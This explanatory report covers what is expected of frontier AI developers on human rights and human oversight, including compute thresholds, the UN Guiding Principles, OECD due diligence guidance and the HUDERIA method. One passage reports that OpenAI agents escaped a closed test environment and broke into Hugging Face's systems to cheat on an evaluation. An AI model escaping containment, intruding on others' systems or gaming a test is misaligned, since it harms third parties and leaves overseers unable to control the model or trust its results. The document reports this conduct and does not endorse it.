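# Human rights and human oversight: what is expected of frontier AI developers

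## Frontier developers, human rights law and non-binding standards

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write, program, analyse and carry out tasks in many fields. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. Governments, UN bodies and civil society groups ask these companies to respect human rights and to keep their systems under human oversight. It is hard to hold a company to either request, because human rights law developed as duties that states owe, and much of what international forums ask of companies has no legal force.

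### Who counts as a frontier developer

Which models count as "most capable" keeps changing, and legislators want a threshold that a company can check before it starts work. They have settled on the amount of computing power used in training. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, through an enormous amount of arithmetic. A developer knows roughly how much arithmetic it has planned, and that amount is a fair proxy for what the finished model can do.

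California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which the legislation archive AGORA lists as *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total, so a company cannot avoid the threshold by splitting training into stages. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must publish a basic report with each new model and report serious safety incidents, but only large ones must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

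The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the bill that the Illinois General Assembly passed use both of California's numbers and repeat its definitions almost word for word. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

The European Union's threshold is ten times lower. *Article 51* of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, regardless of the company's revenue. This puts the model in the class of those "with systemic risk". The company can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can place a model in the class even if it falls below the threshold. The Commission's *General FAQ* gives a much lower figure, 10²³ operations, as a rough guide to whether a model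 is general-purpose at all. A firm that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

These thresholds cover quite different groups. By about mid-2025, the research group Epoch AI had identified 33 models at or above 10²⁵ operations, including one from the Saudi oil company Aramco, which few people would call a frontier developer. The first model over 10²⁶ was probably Grok-3, which Elon Musk's xAI released in February 2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027, with a plausible range from 10 to 80. The American threshold covers fewer models than the European one for now, but within a few years it will no longer single out the leading models unless legislators change it.

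The EU already has this problem. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of further models would soon pass the 10²⁵ threshold and that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. Article 51 obliges the Commission to amend the figure when necessary, but the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still has the old figure. California's Department of Technology must make its first recommendations on the definitions by 1 January 2027.

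Outsiders also have trouble checking which developers exceed the compute thresholds. Many developers do not publish their training compute, and when Epoch AI infers it from test scores, its estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 was trained with between 5×10²⁵ and 2×10²⁶ operations, a range that includes California's threshold.

The thresholds in all three American state laws are aimed at catastrophic risk, which California and New York define as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The EU's concept of systemic risk is wider and includes harm to fundamental rights. The state laws cover roughly the companies relevant to a discussion of human rights, though for reasons that have little to do with those rights.

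### From the chip to the person

A model reaches people through a long chain. The chain starts with the companies that design and make chips, the operators of data centres, and the sources of data. The data comes from writers and photographers whose work is online, publishers that license archives, and contract workers who label examples and rate answers. The developer uses all this to make a model. Often a second company builds a product on the model, and a deployer, which may be a third company, puts the product to use. The chain ends with the people on whom the deployer uses the product, who may never use it themselves.

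In a hypothetical case, a woman applies for a job at a supermarket chain. The chain has bought screening software from a small vendor, and the software sends each application to a frontier developer's model through an API, a connection that lets one program call another. The model returns a low score because she spent three years out of work caring for a child. She knows about the supermarket but probably not about the vendor. The developer sees, at most, one more block of text from the vendor's account. If the vendor had instead downloaded a model with openly published weights and run it on its own machines, the developer would see nothing.

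Information passes mostly from model developers to the firms that build on their models, and much less comes back. EU law requires providers of general-purpose models to give those firms documentation about a model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, technical limits and training data, with an exemption for some open-source models. In the other direction, California and New York both require a frontier developer to publish a way for a natural person to contact it, but these clauses do not require a reply.

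Responsibility, like knowledge, is spread unevenly along the chain. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out that companies that only use, host or build on other people's models are not frontier developers under New York's act. The supermarket and the vendor therefore have no duties under it, though they may still have duties under employment law. The act gives private individuals no right to sue over violations. It also leaves a large developer free to argue that someone else was responsible for a catastrophic harm. That clause would not cover the job applicant's case, but she would face the same argument, that the vendor chose the model, the supermarket chose the vendor, and the developer only supplied a general tool.

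A developer that runs its own chatbot is also the deployer and deals with its users directly. Under EU law, a provider can also "place on the market" a model that it uses only internally, if that use affects the rights of people in the Union.

### International human rights law

Human rights are entitlements that every person has by being human. Modern human rights law begins with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1948. The Declaration is a statement of principle, not a treaty, but in 1966 the Assembly adopted two treaties that turned most of it into binding law. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights covers matters such as life, privacy, free expression and fair trial. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights covers work, health, education and an adequate standard of living. Other treaties deal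 with racial discrimination (1965) and with the rights of women, children and people with disabilities.

None of these texts mentions AI, but UN committees of experts publish "general comments" on what the treaties mean, which can apply existing wording to new problems. *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (Thais, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of water. The economic and social covenant guarantees an adequate standard of living "including" food, clothing and housing. In 2002 the responsible committee reasoned that the word "including" showed the list was open, and that water belonged on it. General comments are not formally binding, but courts and governments take them seriously.

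Lawyers divide a state's duties into three, which the job applicant's case illustrates. The duty to respect means the state must not itself violate the right, so a public employment office may not use a screening system that discriminates against mothers. The duty to protect means the state must stop others from violating it, for instance by banning discriminatory hiring and enforcing the ban against the supermarket. The duty to fulfil means the state must take active steps to ensure people can exercise the right in practice, such as funding a body that can investigate how the software scored the applicant.

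Some of the duties are qualified. A state may restrict expression, for example, if the restriction has a basis in law and is necessary for an aim that the covenant recognises. States may realise economic and social rights gradually, within their means, but the ban on discrimination applies immediately.

The rights that come up most often in discussions of AI are these:

| Right | Main treaty provision | Example of how AI can affect it |
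|---|---|---|
| Life | Civil and political covenant, article 6 | A model helps someone plan a lethal attack |
| Privacy | Civil and political covenant, article 17 | A model reveals personal details from its training data |
| Equality | Civil and political covenant, article 26 | Screening software marks down mothers |
| Expression | Civil and political covenant, article 19 | Automated moderation removes lawful political speech |
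| Fair process | Civil and political covenant, article 14 | A tribunal relies on a score that nobody can explain |
| Work | Economic and social covenant, articles 6 and 7 | Data labellers work in unsafe conditions |
| Effective remedy | Civil and political covenant, article 2 | An injured person cannot find out whom to complain to |

### Why the treaties bind states

Treaties are agreements between states and bind the states that join them. Companies cannot sign the covenants, do not report to the UN committees and cannot be the target of a complaint there. The drafters also wrote the law to restrain governments, because they had just seen what governments could do to their own populations. Some treaties are exceptions and place duties on individuals, as the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court does for war crimes and genocide.

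International law therefore reaches companies mainly indirectly, through the state's duty to protect. One argument for keeping this arrangement is that states have legislatures, inspectors and courts, and might be tempted to leave the work to companies if companies carried the duties directly. But a model can be in use in a hundred countries at once, including some whose governments cannot or will not regulate it. The governments closest to the developers have not accepted all of the law either. The United States ratified the civil and political covenant in 1992 but has never ratified the economic and social one. China ratified the economic and social covenant in 2001 but has only signed the civil and political one.

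### Standards without legal force

Non-binding standards, which lawyers call soft law, fill part of this gap. They include principles, guidelines and declarations that set out what an organisation should do but don't give courts the power to order it. The main standard for companies is the 2011 UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, under which all businesses, including technology companies, have a responsibility to respect human rights.

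Non-binding texts still have practical effects. Thais and colleagues note that litigants, policymakers and companies' own compliance staff routinely cite them. The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models, for example, are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act with authority. But the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so companies have good reason to read them as closely as the Act.

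Even so, three things are easy to confuse when a company says that it "supports" a standard.

An expectation is what others ask of a company, and it can appear even in a statute. Under SB 53, developers are "encouraged, but not required" to report critical safety incidents in models below the frontier threshold. A developer that does not report such an incident may lose some goodwill, but it does not break the law.

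A commitment is a promise made by the company itself. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for handling dangerous capabilities in its models, began as one. A company can word its commitments as it likes and can usually rewrite them later.

An obligation is a requirement that the law can enforce. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider whose model meets the condition for systemic risk to notify the Commission within two weeks. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

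A voluntary practice can become a legal requirement. California's legislators found that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily but that their reporting was uneven. They therefore required large developers to publish their frameworks and comply with them. Developers still write the frameworks themselves, so the law can hold them to their commitments but does little to determine how demanding those commitments are.

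### The two demands in 2026

International forums, including those that issued declarations in 2026, demand that frontier developers respect human rights and provide for human oversight. Respecting human rights means that a company should avoid harming people's rights and should address the harms it is involved in. Human oversight means that people can understand, challenge, stop and reverse what an AI system or its developer does.

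Events in 2026 made both more pressing. *Who Is AI Risk For?* (Domino and Weedon, 2026) describes two. In June the US government used an export control directive that led Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models. The government cited national security but offered no clear process or standard of evidence, and it later lifted the restrictions. Some weeks later OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to cheat on an evaluation. An OpenAI team had noticed an agent from the experiment reaching the internet in May. By September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for the industry to slow down and for third-party evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*).

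Domino and Weedon conclude from the way people discussed these events that treating risk as a property of the model leaves its management to laboratories and their technical experts, and pushes aside questions about rights, accountability and remedy. The Hugging Face case partly supports this. The independent investigators put governance outside their scope, yet their report described several human design decisions that contributed to the breach. Still, somebody had to contain the agent, and that was technical work. A developer that cannot stop its own system is poorly placed to promise anything about the rights of the people the system affects.

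## What it means for a frontier developer to respect human rights

Most accounts of companies' human rights responsibilities start from the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*. John Ruggie, a Harvard political scientist, led the six years of work on them as the UN's special representative on the subject. The Human Rights Council, a UN body of 47 states, endorsed them in June 2011.

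The 31 principles are grouped into three pillars. The first is the state's duty to protect people from abuses by companies. The second is the company's responsibility to respect human rights. The third is access to remedy for people whose rights a company has harmed, which states and companies should both provide. Ruggie chose "duty" for states and "responsibility" for companies because human rights law does not generally bind companies directly.

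Under the second pillar, a company should respect human rights wherever it operates, even where the government does not enforce them. Doing good elsewhere does not make up for failing to do so. A developer that gives hospitals free access to its model still has to deal with a hiring tool that gives mothers lower scores.

### Policy, due diligence and remediation

Principles 11 to 24 set out the responsibility of companies, which covers, at a minimum, the rights in the Universal Declaration and the two covenants, and the core labour standards of the International Labour Organization. A developer therefore cannot address only privacy and fairness. Companies of every size have the same responsibility, though large ones need more elaborate procedures to meet it.

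A company should start by publishing a policy commitment to respect human rights. Its most senior leaders should approve the commitment, draw on expert advice in writing it, and state what they expect of staff and business partners. The commitment should also shape daily operations. At a frontier developer, it should guide the people who set release dates and those who sell access to the model, since their decisions affect the risk most.

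The largest part is human rights due diligence, which examines risks to other people, unlike the checks a buyer makes to protect itself before a purchase. The company assesses its actual and possible harms, acts on what it finds, tracks whether the action worked, and tells the public how it is dealing with the harms. In the job applicant's case, the developer would test before release whether its model penalises career gaps. If it did, the developer would correct the model or restrict its use in hiring, check again once vendors were using it, and publish the results. Due diligence is ongoing because models, customers and uses change.

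A company that has caused or contributed to a harm should help put it right, directly or by cooperating with a court or another legitimate process. Complaint channels, which the Principles call grievance mechanisms, are one way to do this. Where local law conflicts with human rights, the company should obey the law but look for ways to honour the rights as far as it can. This is hardest when a government orders the company to do something that conflicts with those rights.

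### Causing, contributing and being directly linked

How a company should respond to a harm depends on its involvement. Principle 13 of the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, published by the UN human rights office (OHCHR), covers harms that companies cause or contribute to through their own activities. It also covers harms "directly linked to their operations, products or services by their business relationships", even if the companies did not contribute to them.

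The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a body of mostly wealthy countries, uses the same categories in its guidance for AI companies. The OECD (2026), in *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, attaches these expectations to them:

| Involvement | What it means | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| Causing | The company's own activity produces the harm | Stop or prevent the harm and remedy it |
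| Contributing | The company's activity combines with someone else's to produce the harm, or substantially helps or encourages another organisation to cause it | Stop or prevent its own part, remedy that part, and use leverage over the others |
| Directly linked | A business partner causes a harm connected to the company's product or operations, without a contribution from the company | Use leverage so that the partner prevents, reduces and remedies the harm |

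The distinction between contributing to a harm and being linked to it matters most in practice, because a company that is only linked does not have to provide remedy itself. The OECD's 2018 general due diligence guidance excludes minor or trivial contributions and lists three things to weigh: how far the company encouraged the harm, how far it could have foreseen the harm, and how much its own measures reduced the risk.

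Two of the OECD's hypothetical scenarios show when a seller contributes to harm done with its product. In the first, a company sells software that monitors workers' emails and flags negative remarks about their employer. The buyer, which authorities have reportedly already fined for union busting, uses it to identify and dismiss union organisers. The seller contributes to the harm because the software's intended use was likely to cause harm, it had too few safeguards, and the customer had a known record. In the second, an academic institution obtains the same software for a study and then secretly monitors its own staff. The seller has not substantially facilitated the harm, because neither the stated use nor the customer gave cause for alarm.

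A company's involvement in a harm can also change over time. If a developer buys training images from a firm whose workers suffer psychological harm from labelling them, it is at first only linked to that harm. The OECD says that if the developer keeps buying and does nothing about the harm, it may come to contribute to it.

### A model that defames someone

Suppose a developer's own chatbot answers a user's question with a fabricated claim that a named schoolteacher was convicted of theft. Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects people against unlawful attacks on their reputation, so one of her rights is at stake, whatever local defamation law says. The developer caused the harm, because it trained the model, chose its safeguards and runs the chatbot, while the user only asked a question. In the OECD's closest scenario, a company's generative model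 leaks private data in its answers, and the company is also the cause.

The developer should therefore stop the false answers and remedy the harm to the teacher. This is harder than printing a correction in a newspaper, because the developer may not know who has read the claim and cannot simply delete one false statement from billions of weights. It can block answers about her name or program a fixed reply, but a block also hides true information and affects everyone who shares the name.

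If a local news site instead uses the model to write profiles and publishes one without checking it, the site has caused the harm. The developer has arguably contributed if it marketed the model as a reliable source on private individuals, or knew about the fault and did not fix it. If it warned customers clearly and had reduced such errors as far as it could, it is probably only linked to the harm.

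### A customer that profiles dissidents

In the next case, a security contractor buys API access to a model and uses it to read social media posts and rank the people who wrote them by how likely they are to organise a protest. The contractor causes the harm. A general-purpose model is not built for surveillance, so the developer looks more like the company that sold software to the academic institution than the one that sold it to the union buster.

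That defence depends on what the developer knew and did. If its sales staff knew of the contractor's record, or its engineers adapted the model to the task, it has contributed to the harm. Once a journalist or human rights group sends it credible evidence, it can no longer say the use was unforeseeable. If it then keeps serving the contractor without acting, it moves from being linked to the harm towards contributing to it.

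The case depends on what a developer could have known, which gives companies a reason not to ask what their customers do, since ignorance is then easier to plead. The Principles partly remove this incentive, because under them failing to look is itself a failure of due diligence. The OECD suggests setting criteria for flagging high-risk sales, adding further checks before anyone approves them, and making rights policies part of how sales teams earn their bonuses.

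### An open-weight model altered by strangers

The categories fit least well when a developer publishes a model's weights. Suppose strangers download them, retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests, and use it to make sexual images of real women for blackmail. The developer does not know who these users are and cannot switch off their copies.

The developer has not caused this harm. It may also deny being linked to it, because linkage requires a business relationship and an anonymous downloader has neither paid the developer nor signed a contract with it. The Principles define business relationships broadly, to include organisations throughout a company's value chain, but an anonymous downloader is a borderline case.

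Contribution is the better test, since it concerns the developer's own conduct. The OECD counts the distribution of open-source software as deployment, so a developer cannot treat publication as the end of its involvement. Before publishing, it should have asked how easily someone could remove the safeguards and whether people had already misused similar models in this way. If they had, the misuse was foreseeable. A developer has a good answer to the charge of contribution if it removed sexual images from the training data, tested altered versions of the model and held back the riskiest capabilities, but not if it did none of these.

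Publishing weights lets outside researchers inspect the model and lets a hospital run it without sending patients' records to anyone. The OECD tells companies to weigh the benefits of release, and describes a range of options from fully closed systems, through staged release, to free download. It does not settle how much a new model contributes when strangers could already do the same thing with an older one, which is often the main point in dispute. Whatever the answer, the developer has to do nearly all of its due diligence before publication, because it has little power to act afterwards.

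### Severity

Developers cannot deal with every harm at once, so under Principle 24 they should start with the most severe harms and those that would become impossible to repair if addressed later.

Severity has three parts. Scale is how grave the harm is, scope is how many people it affects, and irremediability is how hard it is to restore them to their earlier position. The OECD gives examples of each. An AI system that helps set prison sentences can cause harm of great scale. A biased system that cancels welfare payments for thousands of families can cause harm of wide scope. A chatbot that recommends self-harm can cause irremediable harm.

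A harm can be severe without affecting many people. Wrongly jailing one person based on a model's output would fall far below the thresholds for catastrophic risk in American state laws, but it would rank near the top of a list of human rights harms.

Suppose a developer learns that its model has given 200,000 airline passengers the wrong refund rules, and that a companion app built on the model has encouraged a few teenagers to hurt themselves. The refund problem affects far more people, but the developer must address the harm to the teenagers first because it may be impossible to undo, while the airline can pay the passengers next month with interest. Without this rule, a company would be tempted to begin with whatever was cheapest to fix or most embarrassing in the press. The rule only sets an order, so the developer still has to sort out the refunds.

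The two standards treat probability differently. The OECD ranks risks by severity and likelihood together. Principle 24 mentions only severity and the consequences of delay, and the interpretive guide from the United Nations human rights office warns that low probability alone is no reason to do less about a severe harm. The two approaches will rank most problems in much the same order, but they can diverge for a harm that is extremely grave and very unlikely, which is how many people see the catastrophic risks from AI. The OECD gives a company facing both rare, severe harms and common, milder ones a good deal of discretion, asking it to monitor both and be ready to respond to whichever it "considers most significant at that time".

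### Leverage over customers

Leverage is the ability to change the conduct of whoever is doing the harm. A developer that serves its model through an API has more leverage than most suppliers. A steelmaker cannot take back a girder it has sold, but a developer can stop serving a customer because every request to the model passes through computers that the developer controls or rents.

A developer can first use its contracts. Terms of use can forbid profiling political opponents, require customers to consult the people affected, and reserve the developer's right to investigate. The developer can then limit access. The OECD's examples include checking who customers are, capping the number of outputs, switching off particular features and banning certain uses. The OECD also refers companies to a 2022 brief by BSR, a responsible business consultancy, which describes a "gating" approach that requires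 riskier customers to pass more checks. After a sale, a developer can still withhold updates, technical support or server time.

A developer should end a business relationship only when other measures have failed or cannot work, or when the harm is too severe to wait. Leaving can also do damage. For example, cutting off a hospital group because its billing department misused the model may hurt uninvolved patients. The developer should weigh how much leverage it has, how severe the abuse is, how much it depends on the relationship, and who would suffer if it left. If it stays, it should be able to show that it is still trying to reduce the harm, and it should accept the legal, financial and reputational consequences.

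Withdrawal is less effective when the customer can switch to a competitor or an open-weight model the same day. Developers could agree on common rules for such customers, but competition law limits such agreements between rivals. Even so, withdrawing ends the developer's own part in the abuse, and it may delay the customer and leave it with a worse model.

Customers have much less leverage over developers. The OECD notes that there are only a handful of general-purpose AI developers and that customers may find it difficult or impossible to leave them. A small vendor of hiring software can ask a frontier developer to test for bias against mothers, but it can hardly threaten to switch if the few alternatives have the same fault. The OECD describes foundation models, the general models on which others build products, as possible "control points", where one good check spares many other companies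 from repeating it. If the check is done badly, all of those companies are affected.

### The OECD's guidance for AI companies

Two OECD committees approved the guidance on 26 January 2026, after an expert group of more than 100 people from governments, companies, unions and civil society had worked on it. It applies to AI the OECD's older standards for multinational companies, which are consistent with the Guiding Principles. The guidance is voluntary for companies, but governments that have signed up to those standards have committed to promote them.

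The OECD sorts companies into three groups by what they do:

- Group 1 supplies the inputs, such as data, labelling, computing power and investment.
- Group 2 designs, builds, tests, deploys or operates AI systems.
- Group 3 uses AI systems in its own business.

The supermarket in the hiring example belongs to Group 3, and the vendor and the frontier developer belong to Group 2. A company can belong to more than one group. A developer that also rents out computing power and uses its own model to screen job applicants belongs to all three. Most of the guidance's detail concerns Group 2.

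The guidance has six steps, which the OECD intends companies to carry out continuously and alongside one another:

1. *Embed responsible conduct in policies and management.* The board and senior managers take responsibility for it. The OECD suggests setting thresholds of risk that trigger deeper checks, giving staff a way to raise concerns, and planning how to retire a system safely.
2. *Identify and assess harms.* A developer keeps a register of its systems, looks for high-risk uses and examines those more closely. The OECD's list of such uses includes CV-sorting software, credit scoring, predictive policing, asylum decisions, and mental health advice to minors. The company then works out whether it causes, contributes to or is linked to each harm.
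3. *Stop, prevent and reduce harms.* This step has the most for developers, from securing model weights to releasing a model gradually.
4. *Track results.* The company checks whether its measures worked and looks for risks that it missed.
5. *Communicate.* It publishes the main risks it found, how it ranked them, what it did, and what the system can and cannot do.
6. *Remedy harm.* It provides or cooperates in remedy where it caused or contributed to the harm.

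Some of the suggestions in the third step affect whether and how a developer trains and deploys its models. A developer that is not confident it can train a safe model at the planned size could train a smaller one. If severe harm is occurring, or significant harm is imminent, it should responsibly stop development and deployment until it can manage the risk. After suspending a model, it should set a "high bar" for bringing it back and test the fix thoroughly, ideally with outsiders. People worried about catastrophic risk also ask for these measures, which appear here in the same document as union consultation and data labellers' working conditions.

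However, the practical examples are suggestions, and the OECD says that not all of them will suit every situation. It also accepts that a company with hundreds of AI systems cannot consult affected people at every stage of each system, and that consultation on a specific product may be practical only in high-risk settings. A developer could follow many of the easy suggestions, skip the more demanding ones and still say it follows the guidance.

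AusNCP, the Australian government's contact point for the OECD standards, calls the OECD's guidance the most comprehensive available on AI risk management (*OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, 2026). OECD Watch, a network of civil society groups that campaigned for stronger text for two years, is "disappointed" (*New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*). It objects that the guidance does not set out AI's many risks to people and the environment, and that it contains too little about governments that use or misuse AI. The OECD deliberately left out a fixed list of risks so that the text would not go out of date. That is reasonable for a technology that changes every few months, but it leaves more to each company's judgement. The guidance improves on other frameworks mainly in the areas the OECD says they cover least, which are remedy and engagement with the people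 affected. Its glossary also extends due diligence to a company's business relationships.

### What the UN has said to developers

UN bodies have written a lot about AI and due diligence, but less of it addresses developers than one might expect. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, a panel of independent experts, wrote *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025) for states and businesses that buy and use AI without developing it. The paper also concentrates on "narrow" AI, meaning systems built for specific tasks, so it mostly leaves out general-purpose models, the main business of frontier developers.

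It does say that the responsibility to respect rights applies at every stage of an AI system's life, including development. It also recommends that businesses issuing tenders require human rights due diligence from bidders. A supermarket that followed this advice would ask its vendor for an assessment, and the vendor would have to ask the developer. The report does not specify what the developer should be able to show when asked, how far down the chain its responsibility extends, or what it should do about uses that nobody has thought of yet.

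The UN human rights office returned to the subject in a report of 18 June 2026, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*. The office calls on states to carry out due diligence continuously, from the design of an AI system to its use. *UN rights office calls for stronger human rights checks on AI systems*, an account from the civil society project CADE, says the need is greatest in policing, welfare, migration and military use. García Salamanca's *State Obligations in the Digital Age* points out that the office treats due diligence as an obligation states already have under international law, while most UN reports on technology treat it as a tool for companies. The report gives frontier developers no new duty, but a government that accepts the argument has to check the models it buys and regulate the companies that sell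 them, which would affect developers through contracts and laws.

According to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's summary, a separate report from the same office makes recommendations to companies that develop AI as well as to those that use it, and the office wants states to require due diligence from these companies across the whole AI lifecycle.

The office's B-Tech project, which applies the Guiding Principles to digital technology, is the most practical of these efforts. It has produced a toolkit for building human rights into each stage of an AI system's life. The office and three partner organisations also held a side event in Geneva on 8 July 2026 to discuss human rights in AI. Research ICT Africa's *Human Rights at the drawing board* (2026) explains that the toolkit was made because rights usually come up only after a system is in use, people have been harmed and courts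 have become involved. The Working Group found the same pattern in governments' use of AI, where most analysis of harms came after the damage. A frontier developer also has the most choices in the early stages, when it can still change the training data, the safeguards or the decision to release.

### Too many uses to foresee

Developers can fairly object that these expectations suit a company with one product and a known purpose. A novelist, a tax adviser and a police contractor may all use the same model, and no company can study every use in advance.

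Under the Guiding Principles, companies with thousands of suppliers should identify the general areas where the risk is greatest and start there. The OECD expressly applies this approach to general-purpose AI, where a developer may be linked to harms through hundreds or thousands of customers. Its standard is what the company knows or could reasonably foresee, including misuse. A developer can know that people use language models to sort job applications without knowing that a particular supermarket does. If a harm was unforeseeable, as with the academic institution that monitored its staff, the developer has not contributed to it.

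The objection is still partly right, because a developer can know that a use exists without knowing what it does to people. Whether an applicant with a low score is rejected depends on the vendor's instructions to the model and on the supermarket's cut-off, and the developer sees neither the cut-off nor the final decision. It could examine its customers' traffic more closely, but that traffic is full of other people's private information, so closer inspection would intrude on their privacy. If customers run the model from open weights, the developer has no traffic to inspect. It is fair to expect a developer to test its model for the well-known high-risk uses, pass the results to its customers and respond to evidence of harm, but much less fair to expect it to know how each deployment turned out. Designing such tests for a model with no fixed purpose is the harder technical problem.

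### A company that judges itself

The other objection is that the Principles leave a company to make judgments in which it has a financial stake. The company decides which harms are severe, whether it contributed to them or was merely linked to them, and whether it has done enough, and each answer affects what it will have to spend. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights gives an example from Spain, where the national football league was fined over biometric identification in stadiums, allegedly because it had not first assessed the effects on data protection. The league replied that it was not responsible for processing the data.

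Defenders of due diligence can point out that the Principles provide checks on the company's own judgment. The company should draw on internal or independent experts, consult the people it may harm, and publish enough for outsiders to judge whether its response was adequate. Under the first pillar, the state should regulate it in any case. A practical argument for due diligence is that, before release, only the developer has the model, the test results and the power to delay, so if it does not look for harms at that stage, probably nobody will.

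The safeguards are weaker in their details. The OECD suggests that companies "consider" appointing independent experts to their committees, lets periodic reviews be internal or external, and allows for commercial confidentiality in what companies publish. In a case study, the UN Global Compact's *HRDD Digital and Emerging Technologies and Human Rights* (2026) credits a large technology company's due diligence with safer product launches and fewer incidents of misuse, but it does not name the company, so outsiders cannot check the claim. Companies also have a commercial reason to present themselves well. An article on the OECD's policy site, *The OECD’s new responsible AI guidance*, promotes the guidance as a way for companies to show that markets and societies can trust their AI.

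The objection is therefore a good reason not to treat a developer's self-assessment as proof, but a weak reason not to ask for one. The Working Group recommends that states ensure independent oversight of AI systems and shift the burden of proof for AI-related harms to businesses and public authorities. Shifting the burden of proof would make self-assessment more valuable, because a company that had not looked for a harm, or had kept no record of looking, would have little evidence to offer when someone complained.

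## How to assess a general-purpose model's effects on rights

The usual method for finding a product's potential harms before release is a human rights impact assessment. A team works out whose rights the product could affect and how severely, talks to those people or their representatives, and decides what to do about the problems it finds.

Developers already run other checks that overlap with this one but differ from it, as the hiring case shows. A safety evaluation tests what the model can do or tends to do on prepared inputs, for example whether it helps with a dangerous request hidden in a CV. A data protection impact assessment covers personal information, such as whether the vendor needs the applicant's full work history and how long it keeps that history. EU law requires this assessment only when someone processes personal data, although the assessment must then consider people's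 rights and freedoms generally. An ethics review compares the project with principles that an institution has chosen for itself, which may differ from another institution's.

A human rights impact assessment starts with the applicant and her right to equal treatment. The team can use the results of the other checks, but it also has to find out how many women the software rejects, whether any of them could learn why, and whether anyone could correct the decision. The assessment also covers people who never appear in the vendor's data, such as the workers who labelled the model's training examples.

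### HUDERIA, step by step

The Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, has published a detailed method for assessing an AI system's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) grew out of a proposal by the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. It has no legal force, and companies and public bodies may use all or part of it. The method has four elements, followed by a review that continues until the system is retired.

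Suppose a public employment office wants to screen CVs with software built on a frontier model. Its team would begin with the first element, a context-based risk analysis known as COBRA, which has four steps:

1. *Scoping.* The team writes down what the software is for, what data it handles, how far people intervene in its decisions and whom it may affect.
2. *Risk factors.* The team looks for conditions that make harm more likely, even if they don't cause it. They may lie in the setting (a history of discrimination in local hiring), in the design (unrepresentative training data) or in the way the office will run the software (untrained caseworkers).
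3. *Mapping.* For each right and each affected group, the team makes a first estimate of the harm's scale, scope, reversibility and probability. Scope here includes how long the effects last.
4. *Triage.* The team decides how much more work the system needs. If it is unlikely to affect anyone's rights, the assessment can stop. It can also stop if the team abandons the system as incompatible with human rights.

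Triage includes "zero questions" about whether to build or use the system. The team considers whether existing methods would work better, whether the data is good enough, whether the effects would be fair across groups, whether the office has the staff and money to manage the risks, and how people might misuse the system. These are probably the hardest questions for a frontier developer to take seriously, because the company has already paid to train a finished model before anyone assesses it.

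The second element is consultation. The team identifies the groups with the most at stake and the least influence, and considers what its own members may overlook because of their backgrounds. It then sets objectives, chooses a method and carries out the consultation. The employment office, for example, might meet parents returning to work and disabled jobseekers. However, the Council of Europe lets each organisation decide whether to consult anyone.

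In the third element, the full risk and impact assessment, the team works out how each harm would happen and then rates the same four variables again, with better information. It also considers whether similar systems could add to one another's effects, which matters a great deal for frontier models. If most local employers use hiring software built on the same model, they may all reject a woman because of the same career gap.

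The last element is a mitigation plan, which ranks the possible responses from most to least preferred: avoid, mitigate, restore, compensate. The office could avoid the harm by removing employment dates from CVs before the model processes them, or mitigate it by having a caseworker read every application with a low score. If the harm has already happened, the office could reopen the rejected applications, and pay compensation where nothing else is possible or effective. The plan also lists who is responsible for each measure. The team repeats the assessment when the system or its surroundings change, such as when the office's vendor switches to a newer model.

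HUDERIA lets a team combine the four variables with a formula, a matrix, a set of rules or its own judgement, so two competent teams could reach different results. When the Council of Europe published the text in April 2026, it had not yet written the supporting material on consultation and on who is responsible for what along the supply chain. The method also suits a system with a known purpose better than a general-purpose model. Its example of a "very large" system is a government identity platform that affects more than 50 million people, but the most popular chatbots have far more users.

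### The assessment in Article 27

The EU's AI Act makes a shorter exercise compulsory for certain deployers, mainly public bodies, but not for developers as such. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27*, a deployer must complete a "fundamental rights impact assessment" before it first uses a high-risk system. The assessment has to set out:

- the process in which the deployer will use the system
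- how long and how often it will use it
- the kinds of people and groups likely to be affected
- the specific risks of harm to them, in light of what the system's provider has disclosed
- how human oversight will work
- what the deployer will do if the risks materialise, including its internal governance and complaint arrangements

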